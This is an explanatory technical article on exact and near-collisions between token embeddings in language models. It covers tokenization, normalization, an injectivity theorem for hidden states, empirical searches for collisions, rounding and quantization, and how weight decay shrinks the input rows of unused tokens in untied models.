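# Do distinct tokens have distinct embeddings? Collisions and near-collisions in language models

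## From text to vectors: what a collision between tokens is

A token embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that represents one fragment of text inside a language model. Language models compute only with numbers, so each model has a fixed vocabulary of text fragments, called tokens, and a table with one vector for each token. Two tokens collide when their vectors in the table are identical. The model then computes the same result from its input whichever of the two tokens the text contains.

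Exact collisions exist but are rare. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, looked for equal rows in the tables of eleven models and found none in nine, including OpenAI's GPT-2. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-0.5B had two pairs of equal rows, and Z.ai's much larger GLM-4.7 had 127. Vectors that are very close but unequal are more common. Whether their closeness matters depends on the use. A gap too small to change a model's predictions may still let someone with a copy of the table work out which token a vector came from.

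### From a phrase to a prediction

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes as follows. The vocabulary starts as single bytes, and training repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the learned merges in the same order. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, world" into "Hello", "," and " world", with the space inside the last token. Each token has a number, called its ID. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives the IDs here as 15496, 11 and 995. Close IDs don't mean that two tokens are similar.

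The model then looks up each token's vector in its input table E, which has one row per ID. In the smallest GPT-2, E has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. *Embedding*, a page in the documentation of the widely used neural network library PyTorch, defines this component as "a simple lookup table". For ID 995, the model copies the row E[995] without any arithmetic. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position in the text to each copied row.

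These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position, the hidden state, and in a transformer (the design of most language models) the hidden state at one position also draws on the positions before it. After the last layer the model takes the hidden state h at the final position and compares it with a second table U, the output table, which again has one row per token. The score of token i is the dot product U[i] · h. A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

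p(i) = exp(U[i] · h) / Σⱼ exp(U[j] · h)

Some models use a single table for both jobs, so that U = E, and their weights are called tied. Untied models train two separate tables. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 and Google's Gemma tie their weights, while Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 do not. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the versions with up to 4 billion parameters are tied and those with 8 billion or more are untied. This split makes sense, because tying saves a larger share of the parameters in a small model. In Pythia, a family of open research models, the tables make up about 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter model and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

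In an untied model, a token's input and output vectors point in almost unrelated directions. Lopardo and colleagues measured a mean cosine similarity (defined below) of 0.012 between the input and output rows of the same token in an untied version of OLMo-1B. Fitting the best linear map from one table to the other raised the mean to only 0.574. *Representational Capacity* (2026) likewise reports that the two vectors are largely orthogonal in several untied models. Two tokens with equal input rows can therefore have different output rows, so anyone looking for collisions in an untied model has to search both tables.

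### Normalization before each layer

Many models rescale a vector before a layer uses it. A common method is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper form of an older technique. It divides a vector x with n components by its root mean square and multiplies each component by a learned gain gᵢ. The version in PyTorch's *RMSNorm* adds a small constant ε under the root, which the original formula lacks:

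RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √(ε + (x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n)

Without ε, multiplying x by any positive number leaves the result unchanged, so the result depends only on the direction of x. With ε, this is still nearly true for vectors of ordinary size, but not for tiny ones. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values of ε as 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵. For ε = 10⁻⁶, √ε is 0.001. When the root mean square of x is far below that, ε is much larger than the mean square it is added to, and RMSNorm multiplies x by about 1,000. A vector of length 10⁻¹² then comes out with a length near 10⁻⁹, which is still practically zero.

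The model also retains the length of an ordinary row despite normalization. The layer works on a normalized copy of the vector, but it adds its result to the unnormalized vector and passes the sum to the next layer. Two rows with the same direction but different lengths are therefore almost identical once normalized for the first layer, yet the hidden states after that layer differ.

### Four maps, four questions

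Four maps lead from the text to the prediction, and each could send two different inputs to the same output. A map that never does this is called injective. If one map merges two inputs, no later map can separate them, but a merger late in the chain doesn't imply that an earlier map merged them.

Different texts get different ID sequences whenever decoding undoes encoding, a property that Vieira and colleagues call exactness. If texts x and y have the same IDs, then decoding those IDs must return both x and y, so x = y. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) builds a general theory of tokenizers on such properties of the two maps, from text to tokens and back. A tokenizer that lowercased text before splitting it would not be exact, and "Polish" and "polish" would share their IDs before any vectors were looked up.

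Decoding, by contrast, is not injective. GPT-2's tokenizer always encodes "Hello, world" as 15496, 11, 995, but the IDs 28254, 78, 11, 995 ("Hell", "o", ",", " world") decode to the same text. The sequence the tokenizer produces is the canonical one, and *Broken Tokens?* notes that the number of non-canonical sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. Models do generate non-canonical sequences. In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) had three models write 1,000 texts at each of several lengths, then decoded and retokenized them. At 400 tokens, the new IDs differed from the generated ones in 53.0% of texts from Llama-2-7b, 34.2% from Swallow-7b and 66.4% from Qwen2.5-7b. In a typical case, a model writes "nobody" as " no" plus "body", although the tokenizer has a single token for it.

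In this failure, one text has several ID sequences, each with its own vectors, whereas in a collision several tokens share one vector. The practical problem here, if anything, is that the vectors are too different. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) sets out the ideal that a model should respond alike to all token sequences for the same string. Vieira and colleagues show how far GPT-2 can fall short of this ideal. After a prompt that breaks off at "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the model gives the token " one" a probability of 0.98. If the prompt already ends with the space as a separate token, the probability of "one" drops to 5 × 10⁻⁷, although the finished text would be the same.

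Two tokens collide if their IDs have identical rows in the embedding table. The table is finite, so anyone with the model's weights can check for collisions. GPT-2's input table has about 1.26 billion pairs of rows. Not every row matters equally. Developers often pad a table to a convenient size, for instance from 50,257 to 50,304 rows, and the extra rows belong to no token. Some tokens are also unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces them from text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, a study of tokens that rarely or never appeared in training data, test for this by decoding an ID and tokenizing the result to see whether the same ID comes back. In several tokenizers, including Llama 2's, single-byte tokens that duplicate an ordinary character fail the test. Liu and colleagues repeat the test with the token placed inside eight phrases, because neighbouring text can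 change how the tokenizer splits it. A collision between two rows that no text can select doesn't affect users who type text, but it still matters to anyone who feeds IDs to the model directly.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, different prompts produce different hidden states with probability one. This can't be checked by enumeration, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary. Distinct rows in the embedding table are necessary for this result but not sufficient, because later layers could still map distinct embeddings to the same hidden state.

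The last map goes from hidden states to outputs, and whether two states merge there depends on how we define the output. Two hidden states h and h′ give identical probabilities for every token exactly when U[i] · (h − h′) is the same number for all i, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax. For distinct states this would be an unlikely coincidence, because U has tens of thousands of rows and far fewer dimensions. But if the output is only the most probable token, GPT-2 has 50,257 possible outputs, and a huge number of prompts share each of the common ones. Two prompts can therefore get the same answer from a chatbot without their vectors colliding anywhere inside the model.

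### Equality, closeness and margin

An exact collision is a pair of different inputs with numerically identical vectors. A near-collision is a pair whose vectors differ by less than a stated tolerance. Nikolaou and colleagues use 10⁻⁶ as the threshold for hidden states. Liu and colleagues use the same number to define near-zero rows, which are those with length below 10⁻⁶. Any two such rows lie within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of each other, whatever their directions. The separation margin of a set of vectors is the smallest distance between any two of them, so a set contains an exact collision if and only if its margin is zero.

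The distance between two vectors is commonly measured in two ways. The Euclidean distance ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine similarity, (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), is the cosine of the angle between them. It ignores length, and is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It is undefined if either vector has length zero, which is a practical problem in GLM-4.7, where Quemy counted 128 rows of length zero. Those rows probably account for the model's 127 duplicates.

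Four invented tokens with two-dimensional rows illustrate how the measures differ: A = (3, 4), B = (3, 4), C = (3, 0) and D = (9, 0).

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 4 | 0.6 |
| C and D | 6 | 1 |
| A and D | 7.2 | 0.6 |

A and B collide, so the margin of the set is 0; without B it would be 4. C and D have the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, the same as for A and B, which are equal. C's nearest neighbour is A (tied with B) by Euclidean distance but D by cosine similarity. RMSNorm with all gains at 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶ maps both C and D to about (1.414, 0), with a difference of roughly 10⁻⁷. Dividing both rows by a million changes the outputs to about (0.003, 0) and (0.009, 0). These keep the one-to-three ratio of the rows' lengths because ε now dominates the denominator.

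The disagreement comes from unequal lengths, as the formula that links the two measures makes plain:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 ‖x‖ ‖y‖ cos θ

If all rows have the same length r, the right-hand side becomes 2r²(1 − cos θ), and both measures rank every pair identically. According to Quemy, the rows of Google's Gemma 4 all have the same length by construction. In models where row lengths vary, a very short row can be the nearest Euclidean neighbour of nearly every other row. Two long rows of length r at right angles are about 1.4r apart, but a row near the origin is only about r from each of them. Quemy found that the shortest tenth of the rows in Qwen3.8-27B includes the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the others. These rows are close to the others because they are short, so their closeness is not evidence that the tokens are similar.

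### What equal rows entail

Suppose that tokens u and v have equal input rows, E[u] = E[v], and that two prompts s and s′ are identical except that s′ has v in some places where s has u. The vector that enters the first layer at position t is the row of the token there plus, in some models, a vector that depends only on t. The two prompts therefore give the first layer the same vectors at every position. Each layer computes its output from its input vectors and fixed weights, so the outputs also match, layer after layer. The hidden states of s and s′ are thus equal at every position and every layer, and so are the probabilities for the next token.

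Nikolaou and colleagues mention this as a failure case that an adversary could construct by hand. The argument requires that token IDs enter the model only through the input table. It also doesn't extend directly to near-collisions, because each layer can enlarge or shrink a small difference between two rows.

If two tokens u and v have equal rows in the output table, U[u] = U[v], then their scores U[u] · h and U[v] · h are equal for every hidden state h. Softmax therefore gives them the same probability after every prompt, and training can't change this while the rows stay equal. Some models, including GPT-J and Phi-2, also add a fixed number b[i] to each token's score. In those models, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(b[u] − b[v]) after every prompt.

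Two tokens whose output rows point in the same direction can still get different probabilities. Suppose the four invented rows above form an output table. With h = (1, 0), A, B and C each score 3 and D scores 9, so D gets a probability of 99.3%, even though its cosine similarity with C is 1. With h = (0, 1), A and B get 49.1% each, and C and D get 0.9% each. C ties with A for the first hidden state and with D for the second, but only A and B tie for every hidden state.

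If two tokens u and v nearly collide in the output table, with rows a distance δ apart, their scores differ by at most δ‖h‖, where h is the hidden state. This difference in scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For δ = 10⁻⁶ and a hidden state of length 100, the two probabilities are within about 0.01% of each other.

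## Why distinct prompts almost surely get distinct hidden states

Two rows of an embedding table can be equal, but rows that start as random numbers almost never are. Nikolaou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) extend this observation to whole prompts. They prove that different prompts have different hidden states with probability one in a transformer with random starting parameters, and that this remains true after any finite number of training steps. The theorem applies to the hidden state at the last position after the last layer. It assumes exact real numbers and does not guarantee a minimum distance between two states.

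### Two random rows

Suppose each row is a single number chosen at random between 0 and 1. Two rows then correspond to a point in the unit square, and they are equal only if the point lies on the diagonal. The diagonal has zero area, or measure zero, so the probability that the rows are equal is zero, and we say they are almost surely different. Longer rows are even harder to match because every coordinate has to agree. Adding up this zero probability over the 1.26 billion pairs of rows in GPT-2 still gives zero.

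Two rows that are almost surely different can still be close. In the one-number example, the two rows have about a 0.2% chance of being within 0.001 of each other. In a real table, near-collisions are also very unlikely at the start of training. If the 768 numbers in each row come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice, two rows are typically about 0.78 apart. Even the closest of the 1.26 billion pairs is probably more than 0.6 apart. If rows that started this way are later nearly equal, training must have brought them together.

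A training step could in principle make rows exactly equal. Suppose two rows each hold one number, x and y, and the loss is x² + y². Gradient descent subtracts the slope of the loss, 2x, times a step size from x, and does the same for y. With a step size of 0.5, x becomes x − 0.5 · 2x = 0 and y also becomes 0, so the rows collide after one step from any starting point. With a step size of 0.1, the new values are 0.8x and 0.8y. Rows that start different then stay different, but a gap of 1 shrinks below 10⁻⁶ after 62 steps. The theorem rules out exact collisions like the first case but allows near-collisions like the second.

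### From rows to prompts

The hidden states of two prompts come out of a long computation, and some parts of it, such as RMSNorm, merge or nearly merge vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues get around this by fixing the two prompts and varying the parameters. Let θ stand for all the parameters of the model, and r(s; θ) for the final hidden state of prompt s. For two prompts s and s′, define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

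The prompts collide at exactly those parameter settings where h(θ) = 0.

The proof relies on h being real-analytic, which means that h equals a convergent power series near every point. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, and so are quotients if the denominator is never zero. A transformer combines matrix products, exponentials, normalizations in which ε keeps the denominator positive, and activation functions (the nonlinear functions inside each layer). Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and found that all are real-analytic.

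A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, the function xy is zero only on the two axes of the plane, which have no area. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not real-analytic, and is zero on half the number line but not everywhere. Because h is real-analytic, finding one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different hidden states is enough to show that nearly all settings do.

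We need to prove that such a setting exists. Before the first layer, the last position of "the cat" and "a cat" holds the same vector for every θ, because no information about the first word has reached it. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, works through the argument one layer at a time and states that, at a given layer, either some pair of prompts collides for all parameter settings, or the set of settings with any collision has measure zero.

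For any two distinct prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct model parameters that give the prompts different final states. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, the researchers set the weights of all layers to zero. Each layer adds its result to its input, so the final state is then only the last token's embedding row plus the vector for its position. They choose rows and position vectors that make the two final states different.

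If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, as "dogs sleep" and "cats sleep" do, the model has to carry the difference to the last position. An attention head can do this. It computes a score for each position so far, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and returns the weighted average of vectors called values. In the construction, the first position where the prompts differ gets a score L and all others get 0. In a prompt of T tokens, the weight of that position is then

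e^L / (e^L + T − 1)

With 101 tokens, a score of 9.2 is enough for a weight of 99%. The construction gives "dogs" a nonzero value and "cats" a value of zero, so the head returns different vectors for the two prompts. The remaining layers pass the difference on unchanged.

This construction fails to separate "dogs sleep" from "sleep sleep" because it gives the shared last token the same row as the differing token of the first prompt. Swapping the roles of the two prompts fixes this.

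GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts. The number of pairs is finite, so the probability that any pair collides at the start of training is still zero.

For training, Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient step can't map a set of parameter settings with positive measure into a set of measure zero, as the step with size 0.5 did in the example above. A step of size η replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is now the training loss. The Jacobian determinant of this map is the factor by which it stretches or shrinks small volumes around θ. Wherever the determinant is nonzero, the step is locally invertible and can't reduce a volume to zero. For η between 0 and 1, the determinant is a real-analytic function of θ and is positive when all parameters are zero, so it can vanish only on a set of measure zero. The same reasoning applies to each further step, even when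 each step uses a different batch of data.

### Assumptions that real models break

The theorem assumes a learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2. Llama, Qwen and many other recent models instead use rotary position encoding, which affects the attention scores but not the values. This allows exceptions. If a prompt consists of one token repeated several times, all positions in a rotary model start with the same vector. Each attention head then averages identical values, so it returns the same vector at every position whatever the attention weights are, and the positions remain identical through all layers. A token on its own and the same token twice therefore have equal final states for every parameter setting, apart from rounding errors.

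Many tokenizers prevent this by placing a start marker before the text. The marker's share of attention depends on how many tokens follow it, so the states can differ. Llama's tokenizer adds such a marker, while Qwen's normally doesn't. Von Strauss's analysis covers standard position encodings, but a rotary model without a start marker falls under the first of his two alternatives, in which some pair of prompts always collides.

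The theorem also assumes that the starting values of all parameters are drawn from a joint distribution with a density. Developers usually set normalization gains to exactly 1 and biases to exactly 0, which breaks this assumption. The parameter settings that separate prompts also work with these values, so prompts still have distinct states at the start, but the argument about training steps no longer applies as written. That argument also assumes separate input and output tables, so tied weights would require rechecking the determinant calculation.

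Nikolaou and colleagues cover plain gradient descent, but most developers train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each parameter's step using its past gradients. Von Strauss extends the result to any optimizer whose steps don't map a set of positive measure onto one of measure zero. He includes Adam, but the update formula he gives in support is for plain gradient descent. He excludes low-precision updates and hard limits on weights or gradients. For example, a rule that caps weights at 1 turns both 1.2 and 1.5 into 1. Developers routinely limit the size of gradients when training language models, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover most models in use.

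Nikolaou and colleagues make an exception for equal embedding rows, which they expect only when someone has deliberately engineered the parameters. GLM-4.7 has duplicate rows, but there is no sign that anyone put them there to cause collisions.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from English Wikipedia, the text collections C4 and The Pile, and Python code from GitHub. For each prompt they computed the hidden state at the last position in every layer, then compared all pairs, about 5 billion in total. They counted a pair as a collision if all coordinates agreed within PyTorch's default tolerances, roughly one part in 100,000. They found no collisions in any model. The table gives the smallest Euclidean distance between two prompts in six of the models.

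| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 (14B, 4-bit weights) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit weights) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The smallest value, 0.001, is still a thousand times the 10⁻⁶ threshold used in the paper's plots. These are minimums for one sample of prompts, so adding more prompts could lower them but not raise them. They are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives 0.620 in one place and 1.274 in another for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

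Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from the growing distances that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between prompts. Von Strauss made similar measurements on Llama 3 and Qwen models and attributes the growth to the hidden states becoming longer vectors. After he divided the distances by a typical hidden-state length for each layer, they were roughly constant across layers and model sizes. The scaled distances also showed no trend while he trained a small GPT-2 from scratch.

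He also measured how far the state moves per changed token by dividing the distance between two states by the number of positions at which the prompts differ. In the worst cases, this ratio shrinks as prompts get longer, so a single changed token can be much harder to detect in a long prompt than in a short one.

The closest pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were nearly identical pieces of Python code, most of which differed only by newlines at the end. Prompts that led to the same prediction were further apart. Nikolaou and colleagues added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each. The next token was always "dog", yet the smallest distance in the last layer was 6.227 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.494 for Mistral-7B.

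### What the searches say about tokens

The search over 5 billion pairs is a weak test for collisions between tokens. It can detect two tokens with equal embedding rows only if the sample contains two prompts that are identical except for having one token in place of the other. Such pairs are rare among 100,000 texts from different sources, and rarer still for under-trained tokens, because those tokens hardly ever occur in ordinary text.

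In a second experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues took ten prompts from the sample whose final states were especially close together. They appended every token in the vocabulary to each prompt, including tokens that never appear in ordinary text, and compared the resulting states. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B. Two tokens with equal input rows would have produced equal states, so all input rows in these two models must be distinct.

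The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs per model in this test. That figure fits Gemma, whose vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens yields 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts. GPT-2's smaller vocabulary yields only about 12.6 billion pairs in total if its pairs are also formed only within each prompt.

A smaller experiment with GPT-2 Small appended 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts. The smallest distance between the hidden states of any two continuations of a prompt, averaged over the prompts, rose from 1.85 after the first layer to 4.64 after the twelfth. The states after the twelfth layer were also by far the most concentrated along a few directions. Hidden states can therefore have high cosine similarity and still be far apart.

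Both models in the exhaustive test have tied weights, so the result is only limited evidence about untied models. With tied weights, each training step adjusts the rows of all tokens, because the model uses them to score every token in the vocabulary. In an untied model, the input row of a token that never occurs in training isn't adjusted this way, and weight decay can shrink it towards zero. Equal or nearly equal input rows are therefore more likely in untied models. Llama-3.1-8B is untied, but the published tests on it used only selected prompts, not the whole vocabulary.

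### Rounded numbers

Computers store each parameter in a limited number of bits, so it has finitely many possible values and the probability of a collision is no longer exactly zero. For independent random rows, it is still negligible. Even if each coordinate had only 100 equally likely values, two rows of 768 numbers would match with probability 10⁻¹⁵³⁶.

Rounding can make different rows identical once training has made them very small or very similar. The 16-bit format FP16 has no positive number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and it rounds anything smaller than half of that to zero. Converting the table from 32-bit numbers to FP16 can therefore turn two different tiny rows into the zero vector. BF16, another 16-bit format, can represent much smaller numbers but is less precise for ordinary ones, with a rounding error of up to about 0.4% of a number, compared with 0.05% for FP16.

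*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example of a property that holds for exact vectors but fails in BF16. An earlier theoretical design represents position i by the vector (i, 1, −i, −1), scaled to length 1. In exact arithmetic, each vector has a larger dot product with itself than with the vector of any other position. The vector for position 7 starts with 0.7 and the one for position 6 with about 0.6975, and BF16 rounds both to 0.69921875. After rounding, the vector for position 7 has a larger dot product with the vector for position 6 than with itself, so a lookup for position 7 returns position 6. The two rounded vectors are still distinct because their second coordinates differ.

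Rounding errors can also be as large as the gaps between prompts. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares TinyLlama-1.1B's hidden states for the same input in BF16 and FP16. The distance between them is 0.002 before the first layer and 0.92 after the last. The closest prompts in the search by Nikolaou and colleagues were 0.001 apart in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.620 apart in the last. The comparison is rough because the models are different.

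Errors of this size don't imply that prompts collide, because two prompts processed on the same machine in the same format can still have different rounded states. The errors are a problem for someone who computes candidate states in one format and compares them with a state from another. SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering prompts from hidden states, is guaranteed to work only when errors are smaller than half the smallest gap between candidate states.

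Quantization rounds numbers much more coarsely. Suppose a table has the rows (0.31, −0.12) and (0.29, −0.09). Rounding to one decimal place turns both into (0.3, −0.1), an exact collision. Nikolaou and colleagues tested three models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions between prompts. The smallest distances in the last layer were as follows.

| Model | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
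|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

According to the paper, quantization more than doubles the smallest distance, but this is true of all three models only at 8 bits. At 4 bits it is true only of Phi-4-mini. The larger distances don't necessarily make prompts easier to tell apart, since quantization may also have changed the lengths of the states. The experiment couldn't reveal most collisions between tokens, because it compared whole prompts and didn't go through the vocabulary.

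A model with rounded weights has different parameters but can still compute hidden states at higher precision than the weights. Von Strauss instead rounded the hidden states themselves. He found no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. He attributes the collisions to the rounding, which maps many vectors to the same one.

A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, so a state with thousands of coordinates still has far more possible values than there were prompts in the test. The collisions must therefore come from prompts whose states were already similar relative to the rounding steps. A few very large coordinates could contribute, because if the 16 values have to span the largest coordinate, the steps between them are wide and many smaller coordinates round to zero.

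### Distinct states and recoverable text

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem from hidden states to next-token probabilities. These probabilities are also real-analytic functions of the parameters, so the same kind of proof applies if, for each pair of prompts, some parameter setting gives them different probabilities. The extension depends on the same assumptions as the original theorem.

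Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, distinguishes between a map that gives each input in a finite set its own output and a map that is feasible to reverse. He considers the first almost guaranteed for language models and tests the second. He froze a small transformer trained to predict the next token, then trained a decoder to reconstruct 512-token inputs from the hidden state at the last position alone. The decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right, compared with 4.7% when the transformer was untrained, so training on next-token prediction made almost no difference.

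When Badger instead used a transformer he had trained to reproduce its input, the decoder recovered 33.5% of the tokens, so the method can extract a good deal of text from a state that stores it in a suitable form. The theorem guarantees only that the states differ, so the 5.0% result is consistent with it. Badger also used only about 96 hours of computation on one V100 GPU, and a larger decoder or longer training might recover more.

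## How training makes the vectors of unused tokens shrink or converge

Rows that start as random numbers almost surely stay distinct in exact arithmetic, but training can bring the rows of unused tokens very close together. In an untied model, the input row of a token that never occurs in the training data shrinks towards zero while keeping its direction. In the output matrix, or the shared matrix of a tied model, the rows of unused tokens keep a substantial length but come to point in similar directions. Land and Bartolo described both effects in 2024, and later studies measured them in more detail.

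### Weight decay on unused input rows

Most developers train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks each parameter slightly at every step. If η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient, the decay multiplies the parameter by 1 − ηλ. AdamW also moves the parameter according to its current and past gradients. A token that never occurs in the training text never selects its input row, so the row's gradient is always zero and only the decay remains. After t steps, the row's original length has been multiplied by

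(1 − η₁λ) · (1 − η₂λ) · … · (1 − ηₜλ) ≈ e^(−S)

where S, the accumulated decay, is the sum of ηλ over all steps. With η = 0.0004 and λ = 0.1, the row loses half its length about every 17,000 steps. All its coordinates shrink by the same factor, so two rows that start at right angles stay at right angles while the distance between them falls towards zero.

OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with a public training corpus, provides a good test. Its developers trained it for about 1.22 million steps with λ = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0004. At a constant peak rate S would be 48.8, but the rate falls during training, and Liu and colleagues put the total at 26 to 27. They found 251 near-zero rows in the model, of which 250 have lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹². A row of 2,048 random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a length of about 0.905. Shrinking it to 3.36 × 10⁻¹²,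 the mean of the 250 rows, takes an accumulated decay of

S = ln(0.905 / (3.36 × 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 26.3

which agrees with the schedule.

The small variation among the 250 rows is further evidence. The standard deviation of their lengths is 1.59% of the mean, close to the 1.56% expected for random rows of this size at the start of training. Decay preserves this percentage, whereas updates from occurrences in the text would probably have increased it. Liu and colleagues searched a sample of 364 million training tokens and found none of the 251 tokens, but the sample is only 0.007% of the training data, so the tokens could still occur rarely in the rest. The one row outside the cluster has a length of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, which would fit a token that occurred partway through training.

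Liu and colleagues then reproduced the effect in four small models, each with 500 tokens that never occurred in training. In the untied model with weight decay, the unused input rows shrank to about 0.41 times their original size, matching the predicted factor of (1 − 0.0003)³⁰⁰⁰ to five significant digits. Tying the tables or switching off decay for the embeddings kept the rows at their normal size.

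Row length shrinks exponentially as the learning rate rises, because S is in the exponent. Tripling OLMoE's peak rate would triple S and leave rows of length about 10⁻³⁵. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B has rows of similar length (6.58 × 10⁻³⁶).

The output row of the same token doesn't shrink to zero, because softmax involves every output row at every training step. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 reachable tokens with near-zero input rows and found that 92% had output rows at least 0.3 times as long as the median for their vocabulary. Searching only the output table would therefore miss most of these tokens.

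### An audit of 291 repositories

To see how common the problem is, Liu and colleagues read the embedding tables of 291 model repositories in an October 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face. They counted the near-zero rows (those shorter than 10⁻⁶) and checked which belonged to reachable tokens. The results separate attention-based transformers from gated models such as Mamba, which carry a running summary of earlier tokens from position to position. Hybrid models contain both kinds of layer.

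| Type of model | Repositories | With reachable near-zero rows |
|---|---|---|
| Tied transformers | 80 | 0 |
| Tied gated or hybrid models | 21 | 0 |
| Untied transformers | 152 | 47 |
| Untied gated or hybrid models | 38 | 20 |

None of the 101 tied models had such a row, but 67 of the 190 untied models (35.3%) did. Another 25 repositories had near-zero rows only for unreachable tokens or for padding.

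These percentages don't describe language models in general, because the sample started from the 500 most downloaded text-generation repositories and Liu and colleagues deliberately added gated and hybrid models. Many repositories also contain fine-tuned versions of the same base model, which inherit its unused rows. At least 12 of the 67 affected repositories contain versions or descendants of Llama 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B, so the number of independent training runs is well below 67.

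An untied model can avoid near-zero rows if every token in its vocabulary occurs in the training data, or if training ends before decay shrinks the unused rows that far. A row of length 0.9 needs an accumulated decay of about 13.7 to fall below 10⁻⁶. Developers can also switch off decay for embeddings. The OLMo 2 developers did this, and the audit found no reachable near-zero rows in the OLMo 2 models it covered.

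Many of the affected tokens are ordinary text, such as fragments of Telugu and Basque words in Nemotron models, Mongolian words in Cyrillic script in Falcon-H1, and code fragments with Windows line endings in Mamba-Codestral-7B. In Kimi-Linear-48B-Base, the affected tokens include the markers for the start and end of a chat message. Near-zero tokens make up 0.001% to 0.25% of the vocabulary in the affected gated models, and none appeared in samples of English web text, code or mathematics.

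### When rounding makes two small rows equivalent

The shrunken rows in OLMoE still differ, but the model computes with rounded numbers. The following calculation, which is derived from the formulas and not from an experiment, estimates when rounding removes the difference between two such tokens.

In a standard transformer with 2,048 numbers per hidden state and ε = 10⁻⁵ in RMSNorm, two rows of length 3.4 × 10⁻¹² each have a typical coordinate of about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. RMSNorm divides this coordinate by √ε, which multiplies it by 316 and gives 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹. This example assumes that the token isn't the first in the text, that the attention matrices don't change the length of vectors much, and that a typical coordinate of the attention output is 0.01.

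The attention scores depend on the normalized vector, so they are all within about 10⁻¹⁰ of zero. Softmax takes their exponentials, which round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). Both tokens therefore give equal weight to all positions and get the same average of the earlier tokens' values. Each token's own value also enters the average, but its coordinates are only about 10⁻¹¹. The model then adds the attention output to the original row. In both the average and this sum, adding a number has no effect if it is smaller than half the gap between neighbouring numbers in the format used.

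| Format | Gap near 0.01 | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| FP16 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
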